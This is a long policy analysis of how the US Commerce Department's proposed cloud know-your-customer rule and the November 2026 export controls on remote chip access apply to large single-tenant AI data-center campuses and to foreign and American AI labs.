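The proposed duties fall on companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), so everything depends on that definition. The rule's text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. A service has to meet four conditions to count as IaaS:

1. A company offers it to a consumer. Free trials count.
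2. It provides processing, storage, networks or "other fundamental computing resources".
3. The customer can run software of its own choice on it, including operating systems.
4. The customer typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware.

The definition expressly includes "dedicated" services, such as bare-metal servers. It also covers services in which the provider only keeps the machines available.

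The proposed rule's definition of IaaS sets no minimum number of customers or maximum contract length, so it covers one server rented for an hour as well as ten thousand servers rented to a lab for five years. A lease can also be IaaS, since the 2021 order describes the product as servers "offered for rent or lease" and refers to customers as lessees and sub-lessees. Even if an accountant decided that OpenAI was leasing the machines at Abilene, the deal would still be IaaS under the proposed rule.

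Other definitions determine who has the duties. A US provider is any US person that offers any IaaS product. An IaaS product is American if a US person owns it or it is operated in the United States. American companies that resell someone else's cloud service are also providers, but the foreign subsidiaries of American providers are not.

Under the proposed rule, an account is a formal business relationship for providing IaaS in which the details of the transactions are recorded. Both a negotiated contract and a login opened with a credit card fit this definition.

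### The contracts at the three sites

At Abilene, Crusoe's venture leases Oracle only buildings with power and cooling. It supplies no processing, storage or anything else on which Oracle can run software, so the lease fails at least two of the conditions. The phrase "other fundamental computing resources" comes at the end of a list of things on which a customer can run software, so it doesn't seem to cover power and cooling. A lawyer might argue that it does, since no computer works without them, but that reading would also make the local power company a cloud provider.

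Commerce's explanation of the definition also suggests that it doesn't cover landlords. The definition covers services in which customers don't control the hardware and contract with a third party for access to it, whereas Oracle controls its own hardware at Abilene.

One of the examples in the proposal comes close to a campus. An American company agrees to train a large model for a foreign client, using machines that stand in a building belonging to another company. The company that does the training must report it, and the example gives the building's owner nothing to do. At Abilene, Crusoe's venture is in the position of the building's owner. So is QTS, Microsoft's landlord at Fayetteville. (Crusoe also sells cloud computing, and for those customers it would be a provider with all the duties of one.)

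Oracle's contract with OpenAI meets all four conditions. Oracle supplies servers, storage and a network as part of a cloud service that it sells to many customers, and OpenAI chooses the software. Control of the hardware is the least clear condition, because OpenAI may be able to change the servers' firmware and helped to design the network. But the definition requires only that the customer "typically" lack control of *most* of the hardware. Oracle keeps the management plane and can turn off the servers' power, so OpenAI's influence over firmware and routing probably doesn't take the contract outside the definition.

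Project Rainier is a simpler case. The cluster is part of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud, and Amazon keeps control of the firmware. Anthropic's low-level programs for the Trainium chips are software, and letting customers run their own software is part of what makes a service IaaS. Amazon also appears to own the buildings, so there is no separate building lease to consider.

At Fairwater, Microsoft presumably supplies OpenAI with computing through its Azure cloud, which would make that contract infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The proposed rule would not cover Microsoft's own use of the sites.

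On this reading, the rule covers a one-day rental of a dedicated server but not a 15-year lease of a powered building. A provider could object that Commerce was thinking of hackers who rent a few servers and disappear, not of a lab that commits to spending $100 billion over ten years. But Commerce also gave large-scale computing as a reason for acting, because foreign actors could use it to train AI models for cyberattacks. Only a very large cluster could train such a model, so it would be odd if the rule covered small rentals and left out the largest ones.

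### A lab that owns or leases its chips

The rule's coverage of some newer contracts is less certain. If a lab buys its own chips, puts them in a rented hall and runs them with its own staff, nobody is selling it computing, so the rule doesn't apply. A lab could therefore move outside the definition by taking over work its cloud provider used to do, even if it stayed in the same building.

Oracle also has customers that buy the chips themselves and have Oracle run them. The rule is probably best read as covering this arrangement, because the definition depends on who manages the hardware, and a product that operates in the United States counts as American whoever owns it. The customer would still need Oracle's network and management software, and perhaps its servers, to use the chips. That weakens the argument that a company can't be renting access to chips it already owns.

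An investment vehicle that leases out chips, by contrast, is probably not a provider. Valor's vehicles rent xAI processors on which it can run anything it likes, but xAI runs the machines. At least one of the leases also makes the tenant pay for upkeep, insurance and taxes, whereas the 2021 order describes IaaS customers as free of "responsibility for the maintenance and operating costs" of the servers. If such a vehicle were a provider, a fund with few or no engineers would have to run a customer identification programme for a single tenant.

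In Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's programme for its own data centers, the chip investors only finance the equipment, the landlords supply only halls and electricity, and a contractor such as Fluidstack supplies staff. Quite possibly, none of them offers IaaS. The rule would then cover no provider at the campus, even though Anthropic owned neither the chips nor the buildings. The result could change if the contractor controlled the management plane and in effect sold Anthropic a working cluster.

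### A joint venture and its own parent

The joint venture behind Hyperion, which Meta partly owns, presumably supplies no servers, so its contract with Meta is another building lease.

But if a venture of this kind also owned the servers and rented the computing to one of its parents, the contract between them could be an account. The proposal defines a "person" as an individual or an entity, and it lists both joint ventures and corporations as entities, so the venture and its parent would be two persons. The proposal has no exception for related companies. If the parent also ran the machines, though, it would control the hardware, and the contract would probably fall outside the definition.

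The proposed rule probably doesn't cover a company's internal use of its own machines. Its list of entities also includes a "group" and a "subgroup", which, read very literally, could make Microsoft's AI team a customer of Microsoft's cloud division. But a company that allocates machines to its own staff hardly has a formal business relationship with them, and Commerce gave no sign that it wanted to regulate internal use.

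### A contract never offered to the public

A lab's lawyers might focus on the words "offered to a consumer" and argue that a provider "offers" a product only when it puts it on the market. The definition's reference to free trials fits that reading, because trials are a feature of services with many customers. The parties to a campus like Abilene negotiate the price, the site and the design of the machines rather than ordering from a price list, and they often sign before construction is finished.

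The argument is weak, mainly because the proposal's wording requires only "a consumer", whereas US telecommunications law defines a telecommunications service as one offered to the public. The proposal doesn't define "consumer", but it defines a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider for an account, and it describes a dedicated machine as going to "a single person".

Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to the public, so they would be US providers even if they successfully argued that the rule didn't cover a particular single-tenant contract. That argument would be most useful to a company that had built one cluster for one lab and sold nothing else. SpaceX was close to that position when it first rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it now has Google and Reflection AI as customers too and looks much more like an ordinary cloud provider.

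The table applies the main conditions to each contract. The last five rows describe types of contract, not particular sites.

| Contract | Supplies processing, storage or networks? | Who manages the hardware | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene: Crusoe's venture to Oracle | No | Oracle | No |
| Abilene: Oracle to OpenAI | Yes | Mostly Oracle | Yes |
| New Carlisle: Amazon to Anthropic | Yes | Amazon | Yes |
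| Fayetteville: QTS to Microsoft | No | Microsoft | No |
| Fairwater: Microsoft to OpenAI | Yes | Microsoft | Yes |
| Fairwater: Microsoft's own teams | Yes | Microsoft | No, as there is no separate customer |
| Lab runs its own chips in a rented hall | No | Lab | No |
| Cloud company runs chips that the lab owns | Yes | Cloud company | Probably |
| Vehicle leases chips to a lab that pays for upkeep | Yes | Lab or its contractor | Probably not |
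| Joint venture rents out its servers to a parent | Yes | Venture or parent | Probably, if the venture manages them |
| One-off contract with one lab | Yes | Provider | Probably |

### What Oracle would have to do about OpenAI

If the rule had taken effect as Commerce proposed it, Oracle would need a written customer identification programme setting out how it collects and checks information about customers. It would use reasonable diligence to find out whether OpenAI and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal counts as a beneficial owner anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or has "substantial control" over it. If OpenAI and its beneficial owners were all US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account, so Oracle would not have to verify documents, log internet addresses or report training runs.

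In its introduction to the proposal, BIS describes a slightly wider duty than the rule's text does. Providers would collect a minimum set of data on all customers (name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account), then verify the identity of the foreign ones. The rule's text requires that minimum data only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The difference matters little at a campus, because under both versions the provider keeps the data in its own files and the government would get it only by asking, for example in a criminal investigation.

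OpenAI's account would fall under the rule again if the company gained a foreign beneficial owner. "US person" includes anyone located in the United States, so a founder with a foreign passport who lives in San Francisco is a US person. Only an individual can be a beneficial owner, so a foreign company with 30 percent of a lab would not qualify, but someone who controlled that company might. An investment by SoftBank or MGX, two reported backers of Stargate, would therefore raise the question of which people control the investor and how much of the lab they control through it. A foreigner with a small stake could still count if they had substantial control. Commerce asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean, so it is unclear whether a board seat would be enough.

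The status of OpenAI's account would depend on who owns OpenAI, the customer. Foreign investors in Crusoe's venture or in Oracle would not change that status, although Oracle would have to tell Commerce the number and location of its own foreign beneficial owners.

Reselling computing to a foreign customer would also bring the account back under the rule. A lab with a take-or-pay contract might want to do this if it had more machines than it could use. If OpenAI sublet servers at Abilene to a foreign company, it would become a provider and need its own identification programme, although it could adopt Oracle's by agreement. Selling ChatGPT subscriptions abroad would not count as reselling computing, because subscribers get answers from a model and can't run their own software on the machines.

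### The same machines with a foreign customer

The rule would require far more if Oracle rented the Abilene machines to a foreign lab, such as the French company Mistral. Before opening the account, Oracle would have to collect and verify the lab's details, including its place of incorporation, beneficial owners and means of payment. It would also have to record the IP addresses the lab's staff used to access the account, with dates and times, and keep the verification records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

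Oracle would also have to report to Commerce within 15 days if it knew that the lab was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would estimate the computation used in the training run and give its expected start and finish dates and the chip model. It would also describe how the lab protected its weights, and any incidents of unauthorized access to weights or source code in the previous four years. Commerce left the technical threshold for such models to later rules, which might set it as a quantity of computation.

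In one of Commerce's examples, an American cloud company invests in a foreign company and provides part of the investment as cloud credits, which the foreign company is likely to use to train a model covered by the rule. The American company would have to report this. Amazon has also invested in a lab that uses its machines, Anthropic, but it would not have to report that investment because Anthropic is American.

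The US government would therefore get a detailed report on a French lab's training run at Abilene but no report on an American lab's run on the same chips, even if the American model were more dangerous.

An American lab could still have to report if it trained a model for a foreign client. In the example with the rented building, the company doing the training had to report it, and OpenAI would be in the same position if it trained a model at Abilene for a foreign government. However, the duty to report falls on IaaS providers, and OpenAI would be selling a finished model, not access to machines. The example suggests that Commerce wanted such a company to report anyway. Oracle might be a provider but not know that the run was for a foreign client. The proposal counts deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but Oracle can't normally tell from its measurements whom a model is for.

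### What Commerce would learn about the providers

Oracle and Amazon would also have to send Commerce an annual form about their identification programmes. Each would report how many IaaS customers and employees it had, describe its customers in other countries and list its foreign resellers. Each would also describe how it detected malicious activity and training runs that could produce the kind of large model the rule was concerned with. The answer about training runs might be the most useful to a regulator interested in AI, because it would show whether the companies had any working method of spotting a large run. The form would not list a provider's American customers, its sites or their capacity.

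If Commerce approved a provider's programme to deter abuse of its services, the provider would be exempt from the identification programme and the annual form, but would still have to report foreign training runs. Under the abuse-prevention programme, the provider would have to look for warning signs such as false identity documents, respond to them and keep the programme up to date. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared information with other providers. Separately, Commerce could exempt a particular type of account or lessee.

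The maximum civil penalty under the proposed rule is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In theory, the maximum for Anthropic's commitment to spend more than $100 billion on AWS would be more than $200 billion. Wilful violations could lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. But Amazon would have few ways to break the rule over Anthropic's account, since it would have to do little more than check that Anthropic and its beneficial owners were US persons.

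The rule would also let Commerce restrict or ban accounts, but only those of foreign persons. Commerce could apply this "special measure" to a whole country or to a particular foreign customer after finding evidence of malicious cyber activity. The rule would not let Commerce make Oracle disconnect an American lab.

### Objections to the breadth of the definition

Commerce said it deliberately defined IaaS broadly to reach the many services that hackers use. Its examples go well beyond server rental to include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers; proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for someone else; and services that translate web addresses into numerical ones. Commerce excluded only domain name registration, because it provides no computing.

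The department didn't know how many companies the proposed rule would affect. Its low estimate of 25 covers the main cloud providers, and its high estimate of 1,837 adds every American telecommunications reseller in the 2020 census figures. It acknowledged that most of those resellers probably don't sell IaaS.

In 2021, Commerce received 21 comments on its early questions, and businesses and other commenters disagreed about how broadly to define a provider. Many wanted the broadest possible definition, to catch as much foreign hacking as possible. Others wanted a narrow one that excluded companies selling finished software, or platforms for building it, over the internet. Some warned that the power to ban accounts would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries, and some thought hackers would get around the identity checks.

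The dispute continued after Commerce published the full proposal. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on a wide range of companies and on internet users' privacy, and that the proposal had fatal flaws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that several deficiencies would make the proposed measures ineffective. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* also reported on the resistance.

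These objections are reasonable for a small proxy service, which would have to write an identification programme, certify it every year and risk criminal penalties, but they have little bearing on a single-tenant campus. Even if Commerce removed proxies, content delivery networks and finished software from the definition, a cluster of dedicated servers would still fall under it. A minimum size would exempt most small companies but still cover every large campus. It would not make the rule more informative about American labs, because the exemption for US persons applies to accounts of any size.

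### What survives in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instructions behind the proposal's reporting requirement for foreign training runs and its detailed duties concerning foreign resellers. The 2021 order mentions resellers and sub-lessees, so Commerce might still be able to justify some checks on them. It doesn't mention AI, so Commerce would probably need a new order or law to require training reports.

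The 2021 order itself, Executive Order 13984, still stands. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice of 24 March, extended by a year the emergency on which the order depends. The notice lists the order among the measures taken under that emergency and marks only Executive Order 14110 as revoked. The emergency will lapse in April 2027 unless the president extends it again.

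Commerce therefore still has instructions to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers, but has not done so. AGORA's copy of the proposal, from March 2025, lists it as not yet final. In spring 2026, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that cloud providers had "no binding obligation" to verify customers. In May, Tan pointed out that Chinese companies could still legally rent advanced chips, even in data centers inside the United States (*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). When Commerce acted on remote access in November, it used export licences aimed at data centers that serve companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

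If Commerce finalized only the part based on the 2021 order, Oracle would have to verify the identity of a foreign lab at Abilene but would not have to report the lab's training runs. The result for OpenAI would be the same as under the full proposal.

A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would give Commerce 180 days to issue rules requiring US providers to verify foreign customers. Providers would also have to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency when an entity associated with certain foreign powers was using their services. The draft defines "IaaS" only as "infrastructure as a service", so Commerce would again have to decide how to treat joint ventures, one-off contracts and chips that the customer owns.

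The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, is more precise. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, it uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which closely resembles the one in the 2021 order. The Senate bill applies to customers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Neither bill would require Oracle or Amazon to report anything about an American lab's use of its campus.

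## How US export controls treat renting compute and possessing chips

The difference between renting and owning computing power has mattered most in export law, where for years it determined whether some foreign companies could use the best AI chips. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Suppliers need one to ship advanced AI chips to a Chinese company, even to its subsidiary in another country. Until November 2026, such a subsidiary could rent those chips without a licence.

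### Why renting was not an export

In response to a question about cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to US export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The bureau gave this view in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts an applicant describes.

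The opinion had limits. A provider that sent its customers unpublished software or manuals would be exporting them. US persons also may not provide a service, including cloud computing, if they know it will directly help certain countries make missiles, or any country make chemical or biological weapons. The regulations define knowledge to include being aware that something is highly probable.

BIS also did not require providers to ask about a customer's nationality, and it did not treat them as the exporters of whatever the customer produced on the machines. A foreign lab could therefore rent chips, train a model on them and take the weights home. BIS wrote controls on some model weights in January 2025 but never enforced them, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed them.

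The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reaffirmed the agency's position. It found no export of software when foreign customers used programs on an American server without downloading them, even if those customers worked for foreign governments. The question had little to do with AI clusters, but BSA (2023), a software trade association, cited both opinions in its December 2023 comments, when BIS was considering limits on remote access to AI chips.

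### A lease of the whole cluster

BIS's main argument in 2009 applies equally to large and small customers. If a company rents every machine in a building for five years, the provider still ships it nothing. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that before the new rule, US controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

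But the 2008 applicant had described a service very unlike a single-tenant campus. Software moved each customer's work around a large pool of machines, and the provider could not see the program the customer was running. BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

One of BIS's answers depended on customers sharing a pool of machines. Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS accepted that this ban could not work in a cloud where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. On a single-tenant campus, the operator knows which machines the customer is using. If chips had gone abroad under a licence with similar limits, a barred customer's exclusive lease would probably have breached them, while the same customer's use of a shared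 cloud might not have.

An exclusive lease could also need a licence if it gave the tenant custody of the machines, as a chip lease like xAI's does. A supplier would have needed a licence to deliver that hardware to a Chinese company. A take-or-pay contract needed none because the chips stayed with the provider, even if it cost the same and gave the customer the same chips day and night. Export law therefore depended on physical custody, which matters much less in the accounting tests for a lease.

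Chinese companies have used the difference between renting and possessing chips. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported in June that companies cut off from Nvidia's best chips at home had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia to train their next models. A few days earlier, BIS had issued guidance that shipping advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a licence. Lawyers told Liu that this was more a clarification than a new restriction. The guidance did not cover rentals, so a Chinese lab's Malaysian subsidiary could still rent a rack that a supplier would need a licence to sell it.

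### Checking customers as a condition of buying chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had meanwhile begun to require buyers of chips in China to check their own customers. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, covers Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to send these chips to China or Macau. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

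One condition requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. The application must describe those checks and list the remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries. The buyer must also limit the infrastructure as a service it sells for training and inference.

American cloud companies had no comparable duty, because Commerce had never finalised its 2024 identification proposal. BIS could impose the checks in China because the buyer needed a licence, which BIS could refuse.

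The January policy was also stricter about Chinese companies outside China. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for chips going to their foreign subsidiaries.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS closed much of the rental route with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and which the agency may revise after public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

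The remote access rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide the licence applications.

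The rule does not redefine renting as an export. It puts a condition on the chips instead. Anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them on from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if all of the following hold:

1. The sender knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide computing power to or for a particular kind of company.
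2. That company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
3. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so using a Singaporean reseller between the data center and a Chinese lab would make no difference. Putting the chips inside foreign-made servers doesn't avoid the rule either. Export law normally doesn't cover foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply here.

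Exporters and data centers must investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed places. The test for needing a licence is narrower and concerns only where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore and had no parent company might not need a licence under that test, but the investigation would probably still find its Chinese shareholders. It isn't obvious what the data center should do then. If it had reason to think the Singapore office was a front, it could hardly deny knowing where the real headquarters were.

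A single-tenant campus makes it easier to prove that an exporter knew who would use its chips. An exporter that sells a few servers to an ordinary cloud company may not know who will use them, but a supplier that delivers tens of thousands of chips to a site built to one customer's specification would struggle to claim that.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 units?

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is

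1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

H100-equivalents also measure peak 8-bit arithmetic, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents for any chip. Abilene's estimated 1.02 million is more than 1,300 times that. Each of the newer chips at Abilene counts as about two and a half H100s, so about 300 of them would reach the threshold and fill just over four of the campus's roughly 5,500 racks.

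A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train a frontier model. At the rate Heim and colleagues assumed, it would need more than 19 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a threshold far below what frontier training requires makes sense if a lab can rent from several suppliers. A few hundred chips are also enough to run a capable model for many users.

US export controls also add together the capacity of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites would be a good example if they were abroad. The facilities' distance apart and ownership don't seem to matter, whereas Epoch AI's definition of a data center depends on both.

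A Chinese lab could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It would have 7,000 chips in total but could not easily use them together for one training run. The split would hardly matter for inference. Morrison Foerster expects operators with several sites to ask whether the rule adds their sites together, and whether they should separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It suggests that companies address both the threshold and the aggregation method in their comments to BIS.

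### Chips that are already abroad

If a data center imports chips for a permitted customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, the rule treats the rental as a new transaction. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

This could matter a great deal for a campus with one tenant. If a Chinese lab replaces that tenant, the whole site crosses the threshold on the day the new contract begins, even though no chips have moved. When a shared cloud gains a Chinese customer, only part of its capacity changes use.

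Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that need the next generation of chips, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they want.

Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deals "significant but contestable". BIS presents the new control as a logical extension of an existing one, which required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters or a parent in the listed places. The government's best argument against a single-tenant site rests on the word "for". If a Malaysian cloud company ordered 10,000 chips after promising all of them to one Chinese lab for five years, the government could argue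 that the supplier exported the chips for the lab.

The cloud company would reply that the regulations define an end user as someone abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them, and that the lab never received any. It would add that BIS had twice said that remote use is not an export. The cloud company seems to have the better case, since BIS had let its opinions stand for nearly 18 years and the industry had openly relied on them. Even so, an operator that now applies for a licence has to tell BIS what it has been doing, and the dispute over whether that was legal will make some hesitate to apply.

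### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users, do not need a licence under the remote-access control. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese internet companies, which run these systems at very large scale.

The exemption also depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the operator can see only partly through telemetry. A customer could run recommendation systems during the day and train a language model at night. Operators will therefore have to rely largely on the customer's promises, with usage records as a partial check. If a customer broke its promise and the operator knew, the exemption would no longer protect the operator.

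The table shows how the law treats a Chinese lab in several situations where the chips have the H100's rating. It leaves out a separate requirement, also new in November, for a licence to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

| What the lab does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips for a rented hall in Malaysia | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | The same |
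| Rents 1,000 chips from a Malaysian cloud company | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| Rents 500 chips from the same company | No licence | No licence |
| Rents 1,000 chips there for a recommender system | No licence | No licence |
| Rents 1,000 chips in Texas | No licence | Probably no licence |

Chinese companies can still rent chips outside China more easily than they can buy them. BIS presumes denial when they want to own the chips but decides case by case when they want to rent them, and small rentals are exempt from the control. Wiley similarly concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old exception for cloud services without ending it.

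### Chips that never leave the United States

The last row of the table is the least certain. BIS wrote that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", but a licence is needed only for an export, a shipment between foreign countries or a transfer within a foreign country. If Oracle buys chips in the United States and installs them in Texas, none of these happens. BIS also describes the control in its summary as one on "overseas data centers". So a Chinese lab could probably rent part of Abilene without a licence, unless some other control barred it.

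The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting Commerce control remote access even when no chip crosses a border. The House of Representatives passed a version in January 2026, and the Senate has its own. Under such a law, Commerce could require a licence for a Chinese lab's contract at Abilene. It could also regulate access to chips that a cloud company bought years ago, without having to argue that serving a new customer counts as a new transfer.

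Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the separate licence for the five countries if the exporter reports the shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers both the company that receives the chips and the company that uses them. An American cloud company building a campus in Malaysia for OpenAI should therefore qualify. If a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented all of them to OpenAI, the supplier could perhaps still claim the exemption by treating OpenAI as the user. But OpenAI would face the same objection as the Chinese lab, because it would be using chips it had never received.

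The remote-access control would not apply to either campus while OpenAI was the customer, however large the training run. If a Chinese lab replaced OpenAI, the control would apply above 760 H100-equivalents, whether the parties called their contract a lease, a cloud service or a joint venture.

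## What customer verification adds when the customer is a known lab

The operator of a Malaysian data center may have to find out who is really behind a customer before it knows whether it needs an American licence. But Oracle's customer at Abilene is publicly known to be OpenAI. Verifying a customer like that would be worthwhile only if it gave the government information beyond the customer's name.

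### The argument and its premises

Egan and Heim made the case for customer verification in 2023. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

1. The government does not know who is using enough computing power to train a frontier model.
2. The compute provider knows, or can find out.
3. The provider will report what it learns.
4. The government can act on the report, if necessary by ordering the provider to stop serving the customer.

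In 2023, the government may not have known which companies were at the cutting edge of AI. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which a little-known company might have raised, and they hoped their customer verification scheme would point officials to the leading companies. Officials already know about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly discloses most of the company details that a provider would collect under the scheme.

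The provider knows who its customer is. Egan and Heim reasoned that an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team, so the two companies have met before any work starts. Oracle's contract with OpenAI at Abilene is far larger. Oracle knows much less about what OpenAI's models are for, which its ordinary measurements don't reveal.

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Most of the warning signs they suggested concern foreign adversaries or hidden funding, such as a place on a sanctions list, directors who work for research institutions in a country of concern, or money from an unclear source. Only one sign, a request for far more computing than today's leading models need, is likely to fit a well-known American lab. Commerce's 2024 proposal would not require a report even in that case, because it exempts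 American customers.

The government can also act against a known lab without a provider's help. In early 2026 the Department of War (the US defence department) was in a dispute with Anthropic and had designated the company a supply-chain risk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) records that a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The officials could easily identify the lab, but they lacked a lawful basis for the designation.

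Later work relies less on identifying the customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that customer checks for training usually concern large, identifiable customers anyway. It credits Heim and colleagues with the wider view that providers can also secure systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all use and open their records to inspectors. Supporters of verification can fairly reply that the identity check is only the first step in a system of records, but those records are useful only if they contain something that the labs don't already disclose.

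### What the labs already disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours.

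New York's law also has a registration duty that resembles customer verification, except that it falls on the lab. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the developer, its offices and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

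New York requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A listed company has to name only owners of 50 percent or more. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so it will have to disclose less about its owners than it would have as a private company. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which is small next to Anthropic's revenue of about $1,000 a second in the first half of 2026.

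Outside evaluators see more than either state does. Anthropic's October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. These arrangements are voluntary, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing it to keep its evaluators.

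The table compares these sources with a report that a compute provider could make if the law required one.

| | State laws | Securities filings by a listed lab | Embedded evaluators | Provider's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the lab | New York only | Yes | Not their task | Whatever the lab tells the provider |
| Safety practices | Yes | In outline | Yes, within their scope | No |
| Serious incidents | Yes | If they matter to investors | Possibly | Rarely |
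| How much computing the lab has | No | Mostly in dollars | Possibly | Yes, at the provider's sites |
| When a large run starts | No | No | Possibly | Probably, if the provider may look |
| Who else uses the machines | No | If it matters to investors | Possibly | In part |

New York could reduce the provider's advantage without involving any provider. The statute lets the office that runs the register decide what else the statement must contain, so the office could try asking each lab where it trains models and on how many chips.

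### New owners and borrowed machines

A provider that had to keep its customer file up to date would learn of changes in ownership and could pass them on. Anthropic's share sale is a good test of how useful this would be. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion. Just before the sale, Anthropic planned to issue one special share, carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, to a company formed by its seven founders. A trust elects the majority of the directors.

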